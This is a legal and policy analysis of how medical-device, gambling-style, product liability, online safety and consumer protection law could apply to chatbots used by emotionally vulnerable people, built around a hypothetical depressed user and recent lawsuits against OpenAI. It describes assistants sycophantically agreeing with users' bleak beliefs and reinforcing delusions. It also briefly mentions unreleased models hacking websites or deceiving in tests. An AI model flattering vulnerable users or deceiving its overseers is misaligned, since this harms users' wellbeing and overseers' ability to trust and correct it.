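Adults are entitled to read bleak novels and to discuss whether life is worth living. The European Convention on Human Rights protects their freedom of expression, including their right to receive information. Critics of the Australian bill have called it "Orwellian" (TechRadar's *Australia government wants to ban AI chatbots that create ‘emotional intimacy’*). A relationship duty can interfere less with speech than a content rule because it need not put any subject off limits. A chatbot could discuss suicide honestly without agreeing that the user should give up.

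It is harder to decide which beliefs a chatbot should challenge. A man who thinks his employer is spying on him may be paranoid, but he may also be correct. Similarly, hearing God can be a symptom of illness or part of someone's religious life. A company facing fines might make its chatbot contradict any unusual belief. A safer rule would require that the chatbot not express more confidence in a claim merely because the user has repeated it. A regulator could test this without deciding whether the claim is true.

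Rei-Anderson warns that even the illegal content duties could compromise privacy if they required providers to monitor individual conversations. A relationship duty could be worse, because a provider can't see a pattern over several months unless it keeps records for that long. This privacy objection is strongest where the duty requires providers to find individual users at risk, and much weaker where they change the product for everyone. Training a model to agree less, or testing it on simulated long conversations, doesn't require judging any user's mental state.

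Lauro Fava, a technology lawyer, thinks chatbots would need their own tailored rules, which would make the already complicated Online Safety Act even harder to follow (Pinsent Masons' *‘Tailored rules’ for AI chatbots ‘would add to Online Safety Act complexity’*). The government estimates that the Act covers at least 100,000 services. Fava would prefer laws that state what platforms must achieve and let them choose how. Fraser and colleagues want something fairly similar, though they would probably set more demanding aims.

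The complaints about vagueness and complexity are hard to resolve together, because every detail that makes a duty clearer also makes the rulebook longer. The usual British compromise is a short statutory duty with a code of practice beneath it. It would suit the largest chatbot providers, which have lawyers and safety teams, better than a two-person company with a niche app.

### The worked case in Britain

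If the woman with recurrent depression lives in Britain and her assistant can search the web, the Online Safety Act covers her provider as a search service. The provider must assess the risk of illegal content, take measures against it and keep records. Ofcom's code also expects large general search services to show crisis information when people search about suicide. This rule would have added little in her case, because her assistant gave her a helpline number several times.

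The current duties almost certainly don't cover the replies that probably harmed her most. When the assistant agreed that her friends were tired of her, it was not showing her search results, and no other user could see the reply. Even if ministers use section 216A to bring in everything the model writes, that reply will still be lawful. She is 34, so the mandatory breaks and the promised action on mental health advice will not protect her either.

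She could complain to Ofcom, which might add her account to its evidence but would have no clear power to investigate the pattern she described.

In the EU, the result would depend on which assistant she used. If she used ChatGPT and the Commission read the designation broadly, OpenAI would have to consider people in her position when it assessed risks to mental wellbeing. The AI Act's ban might cover her as someone with a long-term illness, but the assistant's tendency to agree with her would probably not count as exploiting her illness.

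An open-ended duty of reasonable care would give a British regulator much more scope to question the provider, because emotional use of a work assistant is foreseeable. Ofcom could ask whether the provider had tested conversations lasting months, what it had found about sycophancy, and why it had kept a memory feature that carried her low opinion of her friends from one night to the next. If the provider could show that it had reduced sycophancy as far as it knew how and that many users valued the memory feature, it might have met its duty even though she went into hospital.

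## What can enforcers do with laws on deception and professional licensing?

Public authorities can act before a legislature chooses a regulatory class for chatbots. Every American state bans deceptive business practices, whatever the business sells, and every state requires psychologists to hold a licence. Nine states have sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws since June 2026, and Illinois, Nevada and California have added provisions on AI to their rules on health professions.

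### Florida's case, from slogan to penalty

Florida sued first, on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) makes ten claims against OpenAI, most of them also against its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally. Under Florida law, a statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably, to the consumer's detriment. The state can win penalties and a court order for deception without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular person's illness or death, which is the hardest thing to prove in a private injury suit.

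The argument about teenagers is the easiest to follow from start to finish.

1. OpenAI made a public promise. It posted on LinkedIn that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default". The complaint opens with a screenshot of its parental controls page, which used the phrase "Built with safety in mind", according to Creative Loafing Tampa Bay's *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit*.
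2. Florida alleges that the promise was false, because using ChatGPT can lead teenagers to self-harm, cognitive decline and behavioural addiction. It cites tests in which researchers posing as teenagers got a brief warning and then detailed advice on risky behaviour.
3. It alleges that OpenAI knew. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 acknowledged that the model might produce undesirable content when given unsafe input. In April 2025 the company admitted that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous".
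4. It alleges that people relied on the promise when they decided whether to use ChatGPT.
5. It asks the court to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting the risks or failing to warn of them, and to impose up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. A violation is wilful if the company should have known that its conduct was deceptive.

Florida says that ChatGPT has millions of users in the state. If a court counted one violation for each of a million users, the maximum penalty, at $10,000 per violation, would be $10 billion. But the court could count far fewer violations or set a much lower penalty for each.

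Some parts of this argument are weaker than others. Courts usually dismiss vague boasts as puffery, and OpenAI's statement that safety is core to its mission is probably vague enough to qualify. The LinkedIn post is closer to a factual claim, although the word "helps" gives the company some room to defend it. Florida also cites the OpenAI and MIT trial, which did not establish that heavier use made people lonelier.

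Florida alleges, among other things, that ChatGPT's first-person pronouns and emotional language are themselves false representations that it has human characteristics. If a court accepted this theory, a chatbot's output could count as deception by its provider even without any advertising. But most people who confide in chatbots know they are talking to software, so a judge may doubt that a reasonable adult is misled.

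Florida has since raised its demands, asking a court to stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing models without third-party guardrails, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. Such an order would do much more than correct a marketing slogan. The court does not seem to have ruled on the request.

### Eight more states

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. Bernard and Hendrix explain that the suits share lawyers and long identical passages. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims of safety, particularly to parents. They cite OpenAI's unfulfilled pledge of computing power for safety research and the age rating it chose for its app as evidence that its concern for safety was a façade. They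 also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent.

Adults appear in these cases too. The states argue that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions and giving dangerous medical advice, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). This is fairly close to what happened to the woman in the worked case, although the suits mostly give examples of physical danger. Other claims have little to do with vulnerable users, such as Iowa's separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

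OpenAI replied that it has built protections for teenagers and will keep improving them, and that it wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". It also said that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that nearly nine in ten teenage users use it for learning, information, skills or productivity (Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). OpenAI's objection to being singled out is reasonable, since other companies' chatbots also agree too readily with users. Its figures don't answer the allegations well, because a small group of heavy users could be seriously harmed without changing them much.

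States went to court quickly, and those that sued didn't need a new statute or agency. In December 2025 a bipartisan group wrote to OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and others about harm to vulnerable people (Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Continues Fight to Protect Children* (2025)). By June 2026 a coalition was investigating OpenAI, which said it was cooperating (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026)). Four months later eight states had filed suit.

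Getting a result takes longer. Forty-two attorneys general sued Meta in 2023 over similar claims about social media. In August 2026, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state, which included stronger child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram.

States that lack staff can also hire outside lawyers. Steven Blankinship, Iowa's chief deputy attorney general, recommended hiring a private law firm on a contingent fee to investigate OpenAI and handle any lawsuit. The firm takes its payment from what the state recovers, so a small office can afford to take on a very large company. The arrangement may steer enforcement towards cases with big penalties and sympathetic victims, who would usually be children.

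### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, a national ban on unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. On 14 October, the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each, asking for records of security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). A spokesperson confirmed that the agency was investigating possible consumer protection violations. The investigation began in the summer (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*).

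On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic has warned investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models, according to Curi (2026) in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. OpenAI said it would "engage constructively" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*).

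The investigation may do little for people who confide in chatbots, because it responds to incidents in which unreleased models hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests. The documents on safeguards and marketing could still show how a company's private findings about emotional use compare with its advertising. A separate FTC inquiry, opened in September 2025, is more relevant but concerns children.

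The FTC's subpoenas make it look more financially powerful than it is. It usually cannot fine a company for a first breach of section 5, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company later breaks it. In 2021 the Supreme Court also made it harder for the agency to recover consumers' money. Its AI cases so far have typically been small and concerned false claims. In August 2026, for example, Cox Media Group and two other firms agreed to pay a total of $930,000 to settle allegations that they had misdescribed an AI marketing service called "Active Listening" to customers (FTC, 2026).

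### Italy's fine on Replika

European privacy regulators can act against a company with much less reliance on what it has promised. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the American maker of Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because of the risk to children and emotionally fragile people. In 2025 it fined the company €5 million. Mills (2026), in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*, gives inadequate age verification as a ground for the fine. The authority also found that Luka had not established a proper legal basis for using people's data.

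The General Data Protection Regulation applies to anyone who processes personal data, so it covers a general chatbot however its provider describes it. The law works well for a chatbot that stores a user's diagnosis but poorly for one that agrees with the user too much, because a company can collect data with full consent and still use it to write harmful replies.

### Who may offer therapy

Licensing laws exist to show the public who is qualified and to let states remove those who are not. Three states have applied that idea to AI.

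| Law | What it prohibits | Maximum penalty | Does it cover a general chatbot that never claims to be a therapist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, in force August 2025 | Providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it | $10,000 per violation | Arguable, but probably not |
| Nevada AB 406, in force July 2025 | Representing that an AI system can provide professional mental health care, or offering one specifically programmed to do so | $15,000 per violation | Almost certainly not |
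| California AB 489, in force January 2026 | Wording in an AI product's advertising or functionality that implies a licensed person is giving the care or advice | Depends on the profession | Not unless its own output implies a licence |

Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act has the broadest wording. It defines therapy as services provided to diagnose, treat or improve someone's mental or behavioural health. A company can violate the Act by providing such a service, even without advertising it. Read literally, the definition might cover a workplace chatbot that talks a user through a panic attack. But the phrase "provided to" suggests the company's purpose matters, and the Act exempts self-help material that does not purport to be therapy. A company that offers its chatbot for emails and spreadsheets therefore has a good defence.

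In practice, the Illinois law has affected a company that was open about its purpose. Slingshot AI withdrew its wellness chatbot Ash from the state and told users there that the ban left general chatbots free to cause harm. Slingshot had an obvious interest in saying so, but its description of the law seems broadly right. People in Illinois who want to talk to a chatbot can still use ChatGPT.

Nevada's law has a clearer boundary. It bars providers from suggesting, even implicitly, that their AI is a therapist, counsellor or psychiatrist. Its rule against supplying an AI therapist applies only to systems "specifically programmed" for that work. Enforcers could easily apply that rule to a "Therapist" character on a provider's menu, but they would struggle to apply it to a general model that learned therapeutic techniques from its training data.

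California's AB 489 is useful against general chatbots because it covers a product's functionality as well as its advertising. If a chatbot tells a user that it is a licensed psychologist, the developer may be in breach even if nobody at the company wrote that sentence. Device law doesn't settle whether developers are responsible for statements their chatbots generate. California's professional boards enforce AB 489, and each prohibited use is a separate violation. But a chatbot that says it is not a therapist can give the same advice without breaching the law.

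A Kansas bill, SB 405, would depend less on labels and more on conduct. It would ban training AI to act as a healthcare professional, develop emotional relationships or encourage isolation, according to the Kansas Attorney General's Office's *Small State Big Impact* (2026). The ban on emotional relationships could be very broad, and it would raise the free speech objections that companies already make in private suits.

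No state appears to have announced a penalty against a general chatbot provider under the Illinois, Nevada or California law. In August 2025, the Texas attorney general used deception law for a similar purpose, opening an investigation into Meta and Character.AI over chatbots presented as mental health tools.

### What happens to a company that says nothing

To prove deception, an enforcer must point to something misleading, so a provider can reduce its legal risk by promising less. Suppose two companies sell equally agreeable chatbots, one advertised as a safe companion for hard times and the other as a fast way to write emails. The first company is much easier to sue, although a depressed user might have the same conversation with either chatbot.

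The ban on unfair practices can fill part of this gap. In 1984 the FTC decided a case against International Harvester, which had not adequately warned owners that its tractors could spray hot fuel when a driver opened the tank. The agency found this failure unfair, though not deceptive, since the company had made no misleading claim. Under the test now in federal law, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh.

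Florida also makes a claim of this kind. It objects to conduct, namely inadequate safety testing and features that promote compulsive use. Such a claim is hard to prove because OpenAI can say that users are free to close the app and that millions of people benefit from a warm, helpful assistant. A court would then have to weigh harms and benefits that researchers have barely measured, so the case would lose much of the speed that makes deception law attractive.

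A different problem is that a company can give states more evidence against it by studying loneliness or admitting mistakes than a competitor that does neither. Florida relies on OpenAI's technical report and its admission about GPT-4o to show what the company knew. It also uses the loneliness findings from a trial that OpenAI helped to run. Bernard and Hendrix note that the October suits cite OpenAI's admissions about rogue agents.

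Using companies' published safety data as evidence in deception cases could discourage them from publishing it. In these cases, the data helps show that other, more reassuring statements were false, so a company that kept publishing its failure rates and dropped the reassurances would be fairly safe from a deception claim. But its lawyers may find it simpler to cut both, especially since private claimants can use the same data to prove that a danger was foreseeable.

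There is little evidence so far that this has happened. OpenAI gave no new estimates of users in crisis in its 2026 update on mental health, which fits the theory, though it may have had other reasons. Anthropic published its sycophancy rate for relationship advice that year, which a company worried about legal risk would be unlikely to do.

Legislators could weaken the incentive to stay silent by requiring every large provider to report the same figures. They could also limit how enforcers use those reports. American aviation has had a similar protection since the 1970s. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional mistake to a confidential system can usually avoid a penalty. A version for chatbots would need to protect the report while keeping companies liable for the harm, or companies would use reporting to escape penalties.

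### The worked case

If the woman with recurrent depression lives in Florida, the state would struggle to show that her provider deceived her. The provider did not promise her emotional support in its marketing or terms of use. The state's best argument is that the provider failed to tell her that the assistant tended to agree with whatever a user believed. That argument would be quite good if the provider had measured this tendency and still promoted the assistant as a source of balanced advice.

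An unfairness claim fits her case better. Her hospital stay is a substantial injury, and she may not have noticed how months of the chatbot agreeing with her were affecting her. But she could have stopped at any time, and she says some of the conversations helped. If the state won, the penalties would go to the state, though she might get her subscription fees back. A court order could improve the product for other people.

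The licensing laws would probably not help her. The assistant never claimed to be a therapist, so it did not break California's rule. Nevada's law applies only to systems specifically programmed for therapy, and this one was not. In Illinois, the regulator could argue that by offering breathing exercises and worksheets, the provider was supplying therapy without a licensed professional. The provider could reply that they were ordinary self-help material.

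Italy's data protection authority could ask what legal basis the provider had for storing her diagnosis. Companies generally need explicit consent to process health data, and mentioning an illness while complaining about a manager may not count. The authority could order the provider to delete the record or switch off the memory feature for Italian users. That would protect her privacy, but Kirk and colleagues found no effect of memory on health, so it might not have kept her out of hospital.

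## How do the four classes compare, and can they be combined?

Medical device rules, gambling-style duties, product liability and online safety law differ on five questions. No country has fully applied the gambling model to chatbots, so the harm-minimisation column describes a duty that a legislature could create.

| Question | Medical device rules | Harm-minimisation duty | Product liability | Online safety duty of care |
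|---|---|---|---|---|
| What brings a product inside? | The maker's stated purpose, and in the US its design too | The activity, once a legislature names it | An injury during foreseeable use | The type of service, such as search |
| Before harm or after? | Before sale, then monitoring | During use | After an injury | Before harm, across the whole service |
| What must the provider do? | Produce evidence of safety and benefit | Find users at risk, act, check the result | Pay damages | Assess and reduce the risks the law lists |
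| Who proves what? | The provider proves that the product is safe enough | The regulator proves that the provider missed or ignored signs | The user proves defect and cause, sometimes with the help of presumptions | The regulator proves a poor assessment or weak measures |
| Who usually enforces? | A regulator | A regulator | The injured user or the family | A regulator |

### The worked case from release to aftermath

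The next table follows the woman with recurrent depression through the six months, assuming she lives in Britain or the United States and her provider makes no health claims.

| Stage | Medical device rules | Harm-minimisation duty, if enacted | Product liability | Online safety duty (Britain) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | Nothing | Provider sets up a detection system | Fear of lawsuits may prompt testing | Risk assessment, for illegal content |
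| To month 2: late-night talks begin | Nothing | Message about her use, less agreeable model | Nothing | Nothing |
| Months 3 to 5: she withdraws from friends | Nothing | A stronger step each time one fails | Nothing | Nothing |
| Month 6: crisis | Nothing | Offer of a trained person | Nothing | Crisis information if she searches about suicide |
| Aftermath | No duty to report the incident | Regulator can examine what the provider missed | She can sue in the US, but would probably lose on causation | She can complain to Ofcom, which can't resolve her case |

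Without the harm-minimisation column, the three middle rows would be almost empty. Her provider would have had no specific legal duty to act between the first late-night conversation and the crisis, except in places with chatbot laws such as California's, where providing a helpline number would have met that duty.

If the provider advertised help with depression, the device column would no longer be empty.

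### A British test on four scenarios

In December 2025 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, and the law firm AWO published a similar exercise for England and Wales. *UK Laws Do Not Provide Effective Protection From Chatbot Harms* (Smakman, 2025) describes its four invented scenarios. One assistant manages a user's money badly, another gives wrong advice on housing and benefits claims, and a companion chatbot gradually makes a user's politics more intolerant. In the scenario closest to the worked case, a wellbeing assistant seems emotionally attuned but misses signs that a user is getting worse and never directs them to professional help. The user becomes dependent on it and withdraws from other people.

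Medical device law would probably not apply to an assistant marketed for "wellbeing or emotional support", because the company has not given it a medical purpose. In an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Mental Health*, the British government similarly said that general chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini are not regulated as medical technologies, and it advised people to use them with care.

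Data protection law would give the user general information about how the company processes personal data, but this would be little help as evidence because it wouldn't explain how the assistant behaved in a particular conversation.

To win a negligence claim, the user would have to show that the developer fell below a standard of care that nobody has yet defined for such a product. An article in Counsel, a magazine for barristers, applies the Supreme Court's six-step test for new kinds of negligence claim to chatbots. It predicts that the hardest step will be the second, where the court decides which risks the defendant had a duty to guard against. The maker of a wellbeing assistant might have a duty not to give dangerous advice, but no duty to notice that a user is getting worse. Smakman points out that the user's trust in the assistant could also weaken the case, because courts may expect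 people to limit their own losses when they can.

The study found "no meaningful protection" against the harms of these assistants, according to MLex's *UK law inadequate for protection against advanced AI assistants, study finds* (2025). Wiggin's *Advanced AI Assistants* adds that the institute blamed a patchwork of laws written for other technologies and planned to develop recommendations with others.

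This analysis was hypothetical, and no court has tested its conclusions. Parts of it are also out of date, since Parliament has given ministers power to extend the illegal content duties, and the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce has said that a developer may be liable for creating a source of danger. Neither change helps a user much if the assistant only failed to notice something. The woman in the worked case has a somewhat better negligence claim than the user in the scenario because her assistant also agreed with her bleakest beliefs. This matters because English judges have long been more willing to find liability for making things worse than for failing to help.

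### Exposure and abandonment

A law can go wrong by leaving someone exposed to a product that is making her ill, or by driving away a service that was helping her.

A strict rule could cause as many crises as it prevents, even if losing the chatbot harms very few of the people who rely on it. Suppose 100,000 people confide in a chatbot, and it causes 100 crises a year among them. A strict rule leads the provider to refuse such conversations, which prevents 80 of those crises. If 40,000 of the users have nobody else to talk to, and losing the chatbot causes a crisis for one in 500 of them, the rule also causes 80 crises. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

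Medical device rules risk regulating both too little and too much, because they miss chatbots that make no health claims and could make the rest too expensive to offer. British online safety law leaves adults mostly unprotected. A harm-minimisation duty can start with mild steps, so a mistake in either direction does less harm, unless the provider decides the cheapest way to comply is to end people's access.

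Lawsuits push providers towards refusal because people sue over harmful conversations but rarely over being turned away. A user who is turned away has no transcript of the conversation she might have had. A regulator could correct part of this imbalance by making providers count the conversations they end or refuse, and by following up with a sample of consenting users.

People who work on the problem tend to see both errors. CMS reports that Claire Harrison of the MHRA has told British parliamentarians about AI's value in regions with few mental health professionals. Her evidence also suggested that the greatest risks in mental health AI come from systems just outside the device boundary, according to the Big Innovation Centre (2026). Samaritans, the suicide prevention charity, wants the government to bring every chatbot under the Online Safety Act and to tackle the barriers to care, including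 long waits, that lead people to chatbots (Samaritans' *AI Chatbots Policy Briefing*). Shorter waits would reduce the harm from both errors because fewer people would depend on a chatbot.

### When federal approval removes a remedy

In the United States, stricter regulation can take away a user's right to compensation. Under the doctrine of preemption, federal law overrides state law that conflicts with it or that Congress has chosen to exclude. The 1976 device law bars states from imposing device safety requirements that are "different from, or in addition to" federal ones.

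In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter burst while a doctor was widening Charles Riegel's artery. The FDA had given the catheter premarket approval, its most demanding review. The Supreme Court held that this approval barred his state-law claims over the catheter's design and labelling, because a jury that found them defective would in effect be imposing a requirement different from the FDA's. A patient can still sue if the company broke the federal requirements and state law imposes a matching duty.

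In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), by contrast, the Court let Lora Lohr's claims over her pacemaker go ahead. The pacemaker had reached the market through a 510(k) notification, for which the FDA had checked mainly that it resembled an older device. The Court noted that the agency spent about 1,200 hours on a premarket approval and only 20 on a 510(k).

| Status of the chatbot | Can a harmed user sue over design and warnings? |
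|---|---|
| Not a device | Yes |
| Cleared through a 510(k) | Usually |
| De Novo classification | Unsettled, though special controls might displace some claims |
| Premarket approval | Mostly no, unless the provider broke the FDA's requirements |

A chatbot that treats depression without a clinician would probably need one of the last two classes. If the woman's provider won premarket approval for a depression mode, she would get a better-tested product but lose most of her legal claim if it harmed her. A company facing dozens of lawsuits might decide that this protection justified seeking approval. But the protection would probably cover only the approved function, and a provider that replaced the model without the FDA's permission would risk losing it.

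Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority in *Riegel*, argued that a jury sees the patient whom a device injured but not the patients it helped, who are not in court. That is a serious argument, and it applies to chatbots too. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, dissenting, doubted that Congress meant to take remedies away from injured patients in a law it passed after the Dalkon Shield disaster.

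Device status has nearly the opposite effect in the EU. Certification does not bar a product liability claim, and a breach of the device rules can help a claimant prove a defect. Manufacturers must also have enough financial cover for potential claims, which would matter if a chatbot company went bankrupt.

### Compliance, breach and safety records

Where preemption does not apply, following the rules helps a provider defend itself but is seldom a complete defence. American courts generally treat safety regulations as a minimum, so a jury can still find that a reasonable company would have done more. The EU's new product liability directive exempts a manufacturer only if a legal requirement caused the defect. That could happen if a law required chatbots to end every conversation about suicide and a user came to harm after a chatbot did so.

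In Britain, Ofcom treats providers that follow its codes as having met their online safety duties. Following the codes does not block a negligence claim, although a judge might well accept it as evidence of reasonable care.

A user's right to sue a provider for breaking an online safety duty depends on the country. The UK's Online Safety Act gives users no express right to damages for a breach of its safety duties. English courts infer such a right only if Parliament seems to have intended one. Parliament gave enforcement to a regulator that can impose heavy fines, which suggests that it did not. Article 54 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets users seek compensation for loss caused by a breach. If the Commission reads ChatGPT's designation broadly, a user in Germany could sue OpenAI over a careless assessment of risks to mental wellbeing, but she would have to prove that the breach caused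 her illness.

A defendant's violation of a safety statute can also help the claimant in an ordinary negligence case. California courts presume the defendant was careless if the statute was meant to protect people like the claimant from the kind of harm they suffered. A 34-year-old would therefore not get this presumption from a law that protects only children.

Regulation produces records that claimants can ask for. Under a harm-minimisation duty, the provider's log might show that its software flagged the woman eleven times after midnight, displayed a helpline number each time and let the conversation continue. That would be strong evidence that the company knew she was at risk, which is otherwise doubtful when only software has processed her messages. A log of thoughtful interventions would help the provider just as much.

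Medical device law offers a partial model for protecting honest reporting. A manufacturer's incident report to the FDA does not count as an admission that the device caused the injury, and private litigants generally can't use a hospital's report as evidence. Legislators could protect chatbot incident reports in a similar way while keeping the underlying conversations available to courts.

### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

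Congress could change all of this for American users. President Trump signed an order against state AI regulation in December 2025, but a president can't repeal a state statute by order. Six months later, states were regulating AI more and more, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). The White House sent Congress legislative recommendations on 20 March 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026).

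Two later drafts would override some state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June proposal from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The proposal would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September Senate draft that would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies, and let the federal government block unsafe models. Neither draft appears to have become law.

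The legal protections users lose would depend on the exact wording of a federal AI law. In *Riegel*, the Supreme Court read "requirement" to include the duties that judges and juries enforce in injury cases. A federal law that barred state "requirements" for AI could therefore end product liability suits as well as chatbot statutes, unless Congress expressly preserved them.

The House draft's wording seems narrower. A state rule requiring chatbots to show a helpline concerns how a company operates the product, and general product liability law doesn't target AI. A state law that required companies to train their models to agree less would be at greater risk. Another House draft would instead make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

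### Device rules for health claims and a general duty for the rest

One way to combine the regimes is to keep device rules for products or modes that make health claims and put every other chatbot under a general duty of reasonable care. Nobody seems to have proposed exactly this combination, but several proposals would create the general duty and leave device law in place.

In LSJ, a journal for lawyers in New South Wales, Australia's Human Rights Commissioner, Lorraine Finlay, argues that developers and deployers should have an AI-specific duty to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm. She would keep existing laws where they work. Her main objection to relying on lawsuits is that the people most at risk often can't bring them. Fraser and colleagues propose an open-ended duty for companion chatbots, which could serve the same purpose if legislators extended it to general chatbots.

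Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) proposes a federal version that combines prevention with liability. Companies would have to test their chatbots for risks to minors, publish the results and take precautions against foreseeable harm, and families could sue companies that did not. The group points out that companies can quietly drop voluntary safeguards. Its proposal covers only minors, but the same mechanism could apply to users of any age.

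In the worked case, a general duty covering adults would apply to the woman's chatbot from the day of its release, whatever the provider said in its advertising.

The strongest objection is that the boundary between the two halves would still depend on what the provider claims, which would reward providers for claiming less in their marketing. Users would also cross the boundary mid-conversation. In the United States, premarket approval might protect the provider on one side of the boundary but not the other, so a claimant and a provider could argue for years about which side each message fell on. The general duty would also recreate the dilemma over safeguards unless it included an exception for safety features.

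### Duties triggered by measured use

A legislature could classify a chatbot by how people use it rather than how it is marketed. Shi and Fang's team argued for basing the scope of regulation on actual use. Francesca Gennari and co-authors want medical device law to judge a product's intended use by its function, so that some companion chatbots could count as medical devices.

In *Deaths linked to chatbots*, Fraser (2024) discusses whether Australia should list high-risk AI systems, as the EU does, or decide case by case according to how severe and widespread the risks are. He wants safeguards for companion chatbots and the general models behind them, and a power to remove harmful systems from the market. None of these proposals gives a numerical threshold. The EU and China do set user thresholds, but these count all users, whatever those users talk about.

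An illustrative threshold could cover a product if, in any month, either of these is true:

- at least 100,000 people in the country have emotional conversations with it on eight or more days
- at least 20% of its users do so, and it has more than 10,000 users.

| Product | Monthly users | Regular emotional users | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General assistant | 20,000,000 | 200,000 (1%) | Yes, by number |
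| Companion app | 50,000 | 30,000 (60%) | Yes, by share |
| Coding assistant | 2,000,000 | 10,000 (0.5%) | No |

The rule needs both a head count and a percentage, because a percentage alone would exempt the general assistant, which has by far the most people at risk, and a head count alone would exempt the companion app.

The provider could estimate how many users meet the test by sampling accounts at random, without classifying every one. If 1% of the general assistant's users meet it, a sample of 10,000 accounts should usually contain between 80 and 120 of them. That corresponds to 160,000 to 240,000 people, which is above the threshold even at the low end.

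Classifying accounts is a bigger problem than sampling them. Software that wrongly counted 0.5% of ordinary accounts would add almost 100,000 people to the assistant's total, nearly enough to reach the threshold with no real cases. Outside auditors would have to check a sample by hand, reading some people's private conversations with the names removed.

A more basic objection is that the trigger comes late. A new general assistant could gain 99,999 regular emotional users before anyone had to check whether it was safe for them. A provider close to the threshold would also have a reason to push such users away, and some of them might have nowhere else to go. Light duties from the first day, such as testing long conversations, would reduce the risk to users before the threshold is reached. Increasing duties gradually would give providers less reason to stay just below a single threshold.

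### A single statute for conversational AI

A new statute could cover all chatbots that hold open-ended conversations and appoint one regulator to supervise them. It could borrow pre-release testing from device law, graduated intervention from gambling law and a right to compensation from product liability. It could also settle the conflicts between regimes by stating which records are protected, whether compliance is a defence and who may sue.

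Such a law has support, but most of its supporters want something broader or vaguer. The Joint Committee on Human Rights described British AI law as "patchy and confused", with no single body coordinating the regulators, and wants legislation on AI in general. Maastricht University's *Virtual companions, real responsibility* calls for enforceable safety and monitoring standards for systems that imitate human behaviour, and a safeguard named "Good Samaritan AI". Smakman warns that there are "no easy fixes", because the danger depends on who uses an assistant and where.

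Protective measures can also conflict within one statute. Rijo (2026) reports in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI* that the human rights committee's 20 recommendations include due diligence duties for developers and a ban on inferring people's emotions. A broad ban could outlaw the software that detects a user in crisis, unless Parliament made an exception for safety.

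The hardest objection to a single regime is political, because coverage would depend on one definition that the companies it covers would help to write. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that technology companies are trying to shape state chatbot rules so that some of their key products are exempt. An exemption for productivity tools, which might look harmless in a bill about companions, could exempt the assistant in the worked case, as New York's exclusion probably does. Under four separate regimes, a company exempt from one may still be covered by another.

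A single American statute would carry a further risk, because Congress might use it to override state law. If the new federal duty protected only minors, an adult in California could lose state-law claims she has today without gaining any federal protection.
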